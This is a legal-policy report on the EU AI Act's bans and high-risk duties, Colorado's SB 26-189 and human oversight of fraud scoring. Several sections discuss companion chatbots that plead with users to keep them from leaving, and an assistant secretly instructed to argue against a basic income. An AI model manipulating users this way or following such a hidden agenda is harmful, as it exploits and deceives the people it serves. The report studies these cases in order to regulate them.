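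The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but its aims are open, its information is accurate and people remain free to decide. The Commission calls it persuasion when a shop uses AI to read its customers' emotions with their knowledge and uses the results to help them, but it is manipulation if the shop does this secretly to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable, as in a language course whose students know about the technique and have freely agreed to it.

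### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

To distort behaviour materially, a technique must have a substantial effect on a person's ability to choose. The European Commission borrows much of its interpretation from consumer law, under which an authority must show only that a practice was capable of changing a decision, not that anyone actually behaved differently. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can consider a specific individual's reaction if the system personalised its messages. "Behaviour" also includes forming opinions and beliefs.

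The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. In judging whether it is significant, authorities should consider its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether separate effects accumulate.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise hard without rest or water. If some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider had taken no suitable precautions, the ban would apply even though the provider only wanted to help. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Article 5 mainly protects against outcome harm, whereas someone who objects to process harm would object to the hidden technique in both chatbots.

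A provider isn't responsible under the ban for harm caused by outside factors that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee. For example, if a user becomes depressed because of events in their own life, there may be no causal link between the AI system and the depression.

### The dispute over intent

It is unclear whether the ban requires intent to manipulate people, because "purposefully" suggests that it does, while "the objective, or the effect" suggests that it doesn't. This matters for companion apps, whose makers may never have decided that their characters should plead with users.

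The words "or the effect" suggest that the ban does not always require intent, since they would have little purpose if it did. The drafting history supports this reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and effects that nobody intended. A company's lawyers could still argue that "purposefully" must add something, since the legislators could have written just "manipulative", and that such heavy fines call for a strict reading.

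The European Commission reconciles the two phrases by reading "purposefully" as a description of the technique, so neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend any harm. The technique need not come from a human, because a system can learn it in training. The guidelines cite a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on this point. The ban excludes "merely incidental" manipulation only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely.

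This is a sensible reading for systems that learn, and it shifts much of the argument from intent to the more practical question of precautions. A company that never checked how its characters respond to a goodbye could hardly rely on the exception. However, it is odd to say that a technique "objectively aims" at something when nobody has that aim, and the Court of Justice might require more. A cautious investigator would still look for evidence that the company rewarded longer conversations in training, or knew about the pleas and kept them.

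### Exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it applies whatever technique the system uses. An authority doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, because the ban is based on the assumption that these people are already less able to protect themselves.

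The European Commission's examples of banned exploitation include a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, a game that works out which unpredictable rewards will keep each child playing compulsively, and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to desperate people in poor neighbourhoods. The ban doesn't cover learning games or assistive robots for older people unless they exploit their users in a seriously harmful way. It also doesn't cover a bank that considers a customer's age or finances in order to protect them. A system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them, but its operator does if it knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, and doesn't correct it.

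Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may all count as a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't, because anybody can experience it, even though it is the weakness that a companion app is best placed to exploit. A lonely 14-year-old is still covered because of age, but a lonely widower would have to rely on the general manipulation ban.

The case for applying the ban to a child's AI companion is fairly strong. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a system that simulates human emotions, encourages an unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend using it. The Commission also advises a precautionary approach when harm to vulnerable people is uncertain but could be significant.

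### The plea and the secret instruction

For adults, the guidelines' example of a banned companion app is one that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, which may cause significant psychological harm, including suicidal behaviour. An app whose humanlike character only makes people more engaged is outside the ban, as long as it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment.

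The table applies the conditions to a companion app used by an adult, an assistant with a secret instruction about basic income, and a bank's AI adviser secretly instructed to favour the bank's own funds.

| Condition | Companion's plea | Instruction on a basic income | Instruction in a bank's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketed or used | Met | Met | Met |
| Banned technique | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
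| Materially distorted behaviour | Hard to prove from a short delay | Effect too small, aim arguable | Likely if customers move their savings |
| Significant harm | Requires evidence of dependence or worse | Hard to establish | Met if customers lose a lot of money |
| Causal link | Hard to separate from existing problems | Hard to trace | Bank records could show it |

An app's plea for a user to stay exploits the user's feelings just as they have decided to leave, so it is probably a manipulative technique. De Freitas and colleagues showed that such pleas delay people, but by less than half a minute, which looks like the minor influence that the European Commission excludes from the ban. An authority would have a stronger case if it showed that repeated pleas made some users dependent. It would need months of usage records, and would have to rule out that those users were already isolated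 and would have relied on the app anyway.

The secret instruction falls outside the ban mainly because it doesn't meet the harm requirement. Its secrecy suggests manipulation. Its measured effect was tiny, but the ban also covers an aim to distort behaviour, and internal documents might prove one. Even then, a person who has become slightly less favourable to a basic income hasn't suffered a physical, psychological or financial injury. The Commission says that broader harm to society may compound such harms, but gives little support for treating a changed political opinion as significant harm by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly observes that profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

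Each condition is easier to prove if a bank's AI adviser is given the same kind of instruction. The customer makes a financial decision, the loss is measurable, and the bank has a record of both the advice and the transaction. Article 5 is therefore far better suited to hidden persuasion about money than about politics.

### True statements and small harms

One apparent gap in the wording of the manipulation ban is that a system might mislead people using only accurate statements. The European Commission says that deceptive techniques include misleading information as well as false information, and cites a consumer case in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. This answer works well for a chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking an essential medicine by listing only its side effects. But authorities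 must still prove significant harm, so selecting true facts one-sidedly will often be legal.

The other gap is small harms to many people, such as the few minutes a week that each user of a companion app might lose to a nightly plea. The guidelines partly address this, because authorities should consider how many people a harm affects, and brief effects may become significant if they occur frequently. Psychological harm can also build up unnoticed. But the guidelines always require the effects on each individual to be "material and significant". Small harms can therefore add up to a breach if one person suffers many of them, but apparently not if they are spread over a million people. Lost time would count only if it led to something worse for particular users, such as insomnia or dependence.

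This harm threshold keeps trivial cases from drawing fines of millions of euros, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it deliberately high. It also means that Article 5 doesn't work as a design rule, which could forbid a worthless feature without proof that it had seriously harmed anyone.

### Manipulative design under other EU laws

Several older laws have no such threshold, and they continue to apply alongside the AI Act.

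| Law | Who is protected | What it restricts | Must the harm be significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone | Manipulative and deceptive AI techniques | Yes |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers | Misleading or aggressive practices that could change a transactional decision | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Users of online platforms | Interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate | No |
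| GDPR, fairness principle | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | Unfair use of those data, including through manipulative design | No |

Each law has its own gaps. Consumer law covers decisions about transactions, so it wouldn't apply to the Future of Privacy Forum's example of an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into choosing one operation over another. To act against the companion's plea, an authority would have to argue that staying in the chat is a transactional decision, which is easier if the app earns money from advertising or sells extra features during the conversation.

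Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans "dark patterns", which are designs that push users into choices they don't want to make. The ban applies only to online platforms and, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, only where the GDPR doesn't. An ordinary chatbot may not count as an online platform. The GDPR's fairness principle applies more widely. European data protection authorities used it against TikTok, finding that the company had nudged children towards settings that made their accounts public by default. TikTok has challenged the findings in the Court of Justice.

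The GDPR may also be the best law to use against the secret instruction. To argue against each user's view of a basic income, the assistant has to use information about that view. The GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive data, which companies can generally use only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception. If a campaign paid for the instruction, the EU's rules on political advertising might also apply. These rules require disclosure and restrict the use of personal data to target voters.

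### Social scoring and the fraud score

Article 5(1)(c) bans some AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The European Commission interprets the ban on social scoring broadly. It covers companies as well as public authorities. A score can be a number from 0 to 1, a ranking or a label. The unfavourable treatment that results from a score need not cause damage, and picking people out for extra inspections is enough. The ban can still apply when a human makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important part in the outcome. On this point the ban is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies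 only to solely automated decisions.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the fraud score. A welfare agency estimates how likely recipients of household allowances are to be committing fraud, using information with no apparent relevance, such as a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. The Commission considers this prohibited, but it would allow the agency to estimate the risk from lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit, because checking claims is a legitimate aim.

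If a city today ran a model like Rotterdam's, with inputs such as hobbies and mental health history, it would have to show an inspector why each kind of data was relevant. It is hard to see how hobbies bear on whether someone is entitled to a benefit. The city could probably keep a narrower model based on declared income, household size and earlier errors in claims. Whether a fraud score is banned or classed as high-risk therefore depends on its data as well as its purpose.

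The ban on disproportionate treatment covers cases where the data are relevant but the consequences are too severe. In one example, an authority removes children from their families after calculating a score that includes missed doctors' appointments and traffic fines. In another, a tax authority labels parents as fraudsters, stops their childcare benefit and refuses them normal repayment terms. The guidelines cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a similar case.

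Scoring people is legal if the data are relevant to the purpose and the consequences are proportionate to the conduct. The principle is that a mistake in one part of life should not count against a person everywhere else. A lender may assess income and debts, and an insurer may charge a driver more for speeding recorded by a device in the car, if the increase is proportionate. But a life insurer may not set prices using unrelated spending data from a bank.

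### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of police who predict terrorism from a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. In another of its examples, police treat a child as a likely offender because of a sibling's risk score.

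The ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, police who know that two suspects have tried to buy weapons may use AI to analyse their movements. A judge may also use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain someone before trial, even if the tool was trained on factors such as income and employment.

Predictions about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, are generally allowed too. But the ban can apply if police use a high-crime address as part of a resident's personal profile.

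The fraud score could also fall under this ban. The city may not use it to predict a criminal offence solely from personal characteristics, but the ban doesn't apply if it is used to find administrative irregularities. Calling an offence administrative isn't enough to avoid the ban, because courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

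Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions. The ban also covers job applicants and prospective students. Employers and schools may use such systems only for medical or safety reasons, which the European Commission interprets strictly. A system that looks for signs of burnout is prohibited, even if the employer means well. One that detects a tired driver is allowed, because tiredness is a physical state and doesn't count as an emotion.

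The ban exists partly because emotion recognition is often unreliable, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. The other reason is that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse it. Unreliability would be a reason to restrict it everywhere, but the ban is limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its staff, but it may use the same software on its customers, unless this breaks another rule.

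The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices and the way somebody types. It therefore doesn't apply to an employer that uses AI to judge an employee's mood from the words in their emails, although the employee might find this just as intrusive. It also doesn't apply to a companion app that infers from text that its user is sad, even if the user is a worker. The manipulation ban could still apply, depending on how the app exploits that sadness.

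### Faces and other biometric data

The other three original bans limit how organisations use people's physical features to identify or classify them. The Act prohibits using AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that guesses sexual orientation from photos to target advertisements.

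Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious cases. Even for these, they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and a national law that permits the use.

### Intimate images and child abuse material

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. Orrick counts these as two prohibitions. Parliament approved the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

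The ban on child abuse material allows a defence under national law for people who have a right to produce it. This may protect people who train software to detect such material, a practice the Commission had already described as legitimate in its 2025 guidelines.

The same guidelines treated AI-generated child abuse material as a possible case of exploiting children's vulnerability, so an authority would have had to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm. The new bans instead focus on what the system produces and whether the provider took reasonable precautions. They are much easier to enforce than the manipulation ban because an inspector can test the system without finding a victim or working out how that person made a decision. Lawmakers could draft a rule on pleading companions in the same way, by describing the prohibited reply and requiring providers to test for it.

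### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, depends on turnover only for large companies:

€35 million ÷ 0.07 = €500 million

A company with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces the fixed maximum of €35 million, unless it qualifies for the special caps for smaller firms. Orrick says the 2026 amendment extended these caps to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits. The intimate-image ban also carries top-tier penalties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*.

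A city that uses an illegal fraud score might not be fined, because each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined and by how much. An authority could still act against the system itself, and the city would have to stop using the score. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

The first bans took effect in February 2025, but member states had until 2 August that year to designate authorities to enforce them. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum still knew of no announced action under Article 5. Companies and claimants therefore had the guidelines, but no known decision showing how an authority would apply them to a real chatbot or score.

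## What the law requires of high-risk systems

A fraud score that Article 5 does not ban is probably still a high-risk system under the AI Act. A city may use it if the city and its supplier test it, keep records and tell claimants about it. These duties do not apply to most companion apps and general-purpose assistants, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose rather than by how many people they influence.

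### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of these uses, and the provider must determine whether it does before selling the system or putting it into service. The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which isn't binding. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations.

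The table covers the uses that most directly affect individuals.

| Area | High-risk | Outside the list or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Ranking applicants, evaluating staff, allocating tasks by personal behaviour | Telling couriers where demand is high, if they can ignore it without penalty |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating in tests | Sorting applications by the school year applied for |
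| Credit | Scoring people for loans, mortgages or phone contracts | Detecting financial fraud, scoring for premium credit cards |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover | Car and home insurance |
| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility, flagging claims for fraud checks | Sending a claim to the right office |
| Policing | Assessing the risk of offending, judging evidence, lie detection | Money-laundering checks by an accounting firm on its own behalf |
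| Migration | Assessing travellers' risk, helping to examine asylum and visa claims | Verifying travel documents |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from faces, voices or typing rhythm, where Article 5 allows it | Inferring mood from the content of a text |
| Elections | Chatbots that canvass voters, apps that recommend a party | Scheduling rallies, drafting slogans for staff to review |

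A use listed as high-risk can still be illegal under other laws. Genuine human involvement in a decision takes it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission says that such involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is listed as high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

The list treats fraud detection by banks and by welfare offices differently. A bank's system for spotting forged payslips is outside the credit entry. A public authority's system that flags benefit claims for investigation is high-risk, even if a caseworker then decides whether there was fraud, because the European Commission reasons that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspended payments. The Commission's example concerns new applications. Rotterdam ranked people who were already receiving benefits, but the benefits entry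 also covers systems used to reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. Tax relief is excluded because the Commission doesn't regard it as a benefit, so a government that supported parents through tax relief could apparently run a similar fraud model without triggering this entry.

Oddly, the emotion entry makes a companion app high-risk if it infers from a user's voice that she is lonely, but not if it infers this from her words. Adding a voice mode could therefore make an app high-risk even if its pleas to the user stayed the same.

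### Minor tasks and the profiling rule

A provider can exempt a system whose use is on the list if the system does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a report.
- It compares completed decisions with earlier ones, and a person properly reviews any differences.
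- It prepares for an assessment without evaluating the case, for example by finding the relevant law.

The exemption rests on the idea that such systems don't materially influence the decision, and the European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. Exempt software may file a visa applicant's papers under "travel itinerary", but it may not mark some of them as less useful. A chatbot may tell a benefits officer an applicant's age, but it is high-risk if it advises the officer on how the law applies to that applicant's claim. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses them together.

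A system that profiles people can't use any of the four exemptions. Profiling means evaluating or predicting something about a person by automated processing of their personal data. A profile is already a judgement about the person, and officials are likely to act on it, so it is hard to describe as a minor preparatory step. Software that assesses a shipping container by its route and contents doesn't profile anyone. A tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies could be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. The fraud score uses facts such as age and language skills to predict how each recipient is likely to behave, so the city can't exempt it by calling the ranking a first step before the real investigation.

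Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing that registration, but Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version, according to the law firm Cooley. Registration is a useful safeguard because without it an authority might never learn that a provider had exempted itself. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

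### The provider's duties

Suppose a city buys a new fraud score from a software company in 2028. The company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

The company must start with risk management under Article 9. It must identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. For example, officials might treat a high fraud score as proof of guilt.

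Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Records of past investigations may not be representative enough. If caseworkers mostly investigated single mothers, the records contain mostly single mothers' mistakes, and a model trained on them can't learn how often other people make the same mistakes. Investigating a random sample of claims would produce more representative data.

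The company must also examine the data for bias. To check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, it may need data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act permits the company to use this data if strictly necessary. According to Orrick, the conditions include considering synthetic or less sensitive data first, limiting access and deleting the data promptly.

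The law also requires technical documentation, from which an authority can assess whether the system complies, and automatic logs of the system's operation. A useful log for a fraud score would record which version of the model scored a claimant and what data it used. The company must give the city instructions that explain what the system is for and where it is unreliable.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company must state in those instructions. The Act sets no minimum, and the choice of measure can hide a great deal. Suppose that 600 of 30,000 recipients are committing fraud, and that the model flags 3,000 people, including 300 of the 600. It is right about the 300 and about the 26,700 honest people it leaves alone:

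(300 + 26,700) ÷ 30,000 = 90%

The company could advertise an accuracy of 90%, even though 2,700 of the 3,000 people flagged are innocent. A model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The city should instead ask what share of flagged people are innocent and whether that share differs between groups.

Technical standards are supposed to give words such as "appropriate" a precise meaning. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

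Finally, the company registers the system in the EU database and declares that it complies with the Act. That declaration is based on an assessment, which the company carries out itself for most uses on the list, including this one.

### The deployer's duties

The city must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and make sure that any data the city supplies are relevant. If the city has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority. As a public body, the city must also register its use of the system, and it may not use a high-risk system that the provider has failed to register. Police and migration authorities register in a section of the database that is closed to the public.

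The city must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for a claimant who learns about the score only at the end of a long investigation, so the city should keep the logs until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

The city must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the system. The assessment must describe how and how often the city will use the score, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. This duty belongs with the deployer because a software company can't know, for example, whether the city suspends a family's payments during an investigation. The city must send the results to the supervising authority, but the Act doesn't say how serious a risk has to be before the city must abandon its plan.

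Lenders and providers of life and health insurance must carry out this assessment too. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to, even if it uses a high-risk tool to reject most of its applicants. But it must inform workers and their representatives before it uses such a system in the workplace.

The city must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This would have been of limited help to people in Rotterdam, because a letter telling every recipient that the city uses a fraud score would seem to meet the requirement without revealing who had a high score.

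Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The city must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions, this right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so a claimant whose benefit a caseworker has cut can use it. Someone the city investigated and cleared would first have to show that the investigation was itself a decision with significant effects. The article sets no deadline for the explanation.

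### Systems already in use

For private companies, the Act's protection for older systems never expires unless a system's design changes significantly. Cooley explains that the protection covers the whole type and model. A vendor that sold one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, just before the duties begin, could therefore keep selling the same version to new employers for years.

The rule also discourages improvement. If a vendor finds that its tool underrates older applicants, rebuilding the tool might count as a significant change and trigger all the new duties, so leaving the fault alone could be cheaper. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, but rejected applicants would have to suspect the fault before they could use that law.

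Public authorities' systems lose this protection on 2 August 2030. Cooley applies that deadline to all public-authority systems, so a city that buys a fraud-scoring system in 2028 would have two more years to comply. The European Commission applies it only to older systems, so the city would have to comply at once. The Commission's reading seems better, because the deadline appears in the article on systems already on the market.

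### General chatbots and the missing entry

A chatbot with 100 million users isn't high-risk if its purpose isn't on the list. But under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude a use if the company's adverts show recruiters using the chatbot to compare candidates. An employer that adapts an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

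These rules mostly concern chatbots that help someone make decisions about other people. They do little about a chatbot's influence on its user, because no entry outside those on elections and biometric emotion recognition covers flattery, emotional dependence or one-sided argument.

The Commission reviews the list every year and can add new uses, but only within the eight existing areas. Companionship isn't one of them, so classifying companion apps as high-risk would probably require new legislation. The Act also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the voluntary code of practice for those companies lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. A companion app built on a small model could fall outside those duties as well, even though developers can train small models to be highly persuasive.

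Adding companion apps to the current high-risk list wouldn't work very well. The risk management requirement would be useful, since a provider would have to test how its characters respond when users say goodbye. But the duties to give notice and explanations assume that somebody has made a decision about a person, and nobody has made one when a user stays up late to comfort a chatbot. Companion apps need their own rules, which could include the testing requirement and omit the rest.

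### The election entry and the secret instruction

The election entry offers the best chance of regulating the secretly instructed assistant as high-risk. It covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, if people are directly exposed to the output. An assistant instructed to argue against a basic income seems to meet both conditions in the weeks before a referendum on the policy, but probably falls outside the entry when no vote is planned.

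The European Commission doesn't require the influence to succeed. The tiny effect that Velez and colleagues measured would therefore be no defence.

A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes about it, and a company that hides its campaign won't mention the campaign there. Read literally, the law would therefore treat an openly partisan chatbot as high-risk but not a secretly partisan one.

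The European Commission's draft guidelines offer a way round this. They exclude general-purpose systems that have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral information. An assistant with instructions to campaign clearly lacks such safeguards. The European Partnership for Democracy also concludes that a general chatbot without them could count as a voting-advice tool, but it finds the point "somewhat buried in the drafting" and wants the Commission to state it as a clear rule. The assistant would therefore probably count as high-risk under the draft, though the final guidelines or a court could decide otherwise. If an outside campaign group secretly configured the assistant, the group might also become its provider by changing the system's purpose.

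The high-risk label wouldn't stop the campaign, because the European Commission regards political persuasion as legitimate if it follows the law. The most useful duty would be registration, because a public database entry that gave the assistant's real purpose would end the secrecy, and voters could allow for the bias. The right to an explanation wouldn't help, since nobody has made a decision about the voter. A company willing to hide the instruction might also fail to register the system, so the duty would work only if somebody found out.

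The entry is also odd in treating a chatbot that persuades voters to support a candidate as high-risk, but not a system that drafts campaign messages for party staff to check and send, even if voters read the same words.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 law resembled the EU's approach, but its 2026 replacement, SB 26-189, drops most of the duties that applied before a decision. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, it removes the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. The new law keeps versions of the older law's rights to reasons for adverse decisions, correction and an appeal.

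| | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Provider checks data for bias | Duty of care on developers and deployers | Existing discrimination law only |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies, lenders, life and health insurers | Deployers | None |
| Notice of use | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | On request, with no set deadline | Reasons for an adverse decision | Within 30 days of an adverse decision |
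| Correcting data | Left to the GDPR | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review for the person affected | Left to the GDPR | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's new act, developers must tell deployers what their system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it shouldn't be used. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years. If a company used the system to reject someone, its notice must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how to ask for more information. The person can then correct false data and request a review.

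The best argument for the older approach is that individual complaints rarely reveal discrimination. Suppose that an employer rejects 380 of 400 applicants with the help of a ranking tool, and that 5% of those rejected ask for a review:

380 × 0.05 = 19 people

A reviewer might correct a mistake in some of the 19 files. But if the tool rejects older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones, none of the 19 applicants can see this in their own file. An impact assessment that compared all 400 results could reveal it. The employer and the developer also have the data and expertise, whereas a rejected applicant has little time and perhaps no idea what to ask.

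SB 26-189 also limits the rights it gives individuals. An applicant can correct a wrong graduation date but has no right to correct the low score that the tool calculated from it. A company with 10,000 applicants may argue that reviewing every rejection isn't commercially reasonable. EPIC objects that many organisations likely to use these systems are exempt and that individuals can't sue under the act.

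The case for the new law is that its duties are cheaper to meet and more definite. Governor Jared Polis, who signed both laws, warned in 2024 of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A small employer that buys a hiring tool may be unable to test it properly, and could end up copying its impact assessment from the vendor. An authority can easily check whether a company sent a notice within 30 days, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company took reasonable care. Colorado also left its discrimination laws in place. If somebody wins a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other.

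Colorado never enforced the 2024 law, partly because of xAI's lawsuit, so nobody knows whether its impact assessments would have prevented discrimination. But the two approaches catch different errors, and a law could combine them at a reasonable cost. Developers could test a tool for bias once, before selling it to hundreds of employers, and large employers could check their own results each year. Smaller employers would only have to give notice, reasons and a review. The EU could usefully copy Colorado's 30-day deadline.

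## What makes human oversight effective

Most laws on automated decisions rely on a person who can correct the machine. A city that scores claims for fraud might have a caseworker look at every flagged file before an investigation begins. How well this protects claimants depends on how much time the caseworker has, what evidence they can see besides the score, and whether anyone checks their corrections.

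### Approval, monitoring and appeal

If a caseworker has to approve each decision, a fraud flag has no effect until the caseworker agrees with it. This can prevent harm, but caseworkers see only the files they receive. They can find out that a claimant's suspicious savings belong to her mother, but they won't notice that the scoring system misses a whole type of fraud.

In monitoring, a supervisor watches how the system behaves overall instead of reviewing individual files, and can pause it. If the score flags twice as many people in March as in February, the supervisor may discover that someone changed a data field. Those figures would not show a detail of one person's case, such as the mother's savings.

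Review on appeal starts only when the affected person objects. It brings in the person who knows most about the case, but usually after the damage has begun. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, California generally lets businesses offer either an opt-out from automated decision-making or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, because they have to review only the cases of people who complain.

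### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

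- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For a fraud score, the provider might show caseworkers which facts raised a claimant's score and warn them that the model is unreliable for self-employed people. A named official who can suspend all referrals is the closest equivalent to a stop button, which makes more sense for a robot.

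Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

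Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly covers what overseers must be able to do and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers when over-reliance also depends on design and context. If a city uses an AI system to score case files, the provider can warn caseworkers not to trust the score too much, but the city decides whether they have two minutes or an hour for each file. The Act requires the city to assign competent staff but doesn't limit their caseload.

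### Colorado's standard for a meaningful review

Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a person reviewing an individual decision must have authority to override it, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also be trained for the task and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. Developers don't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets to meet this requirement.

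This is a good standard, but a company has to meet it only after an adverse decision, only if the person asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law probably also excludes the fraud score. A city could still adopt the standard for its caseworkers.

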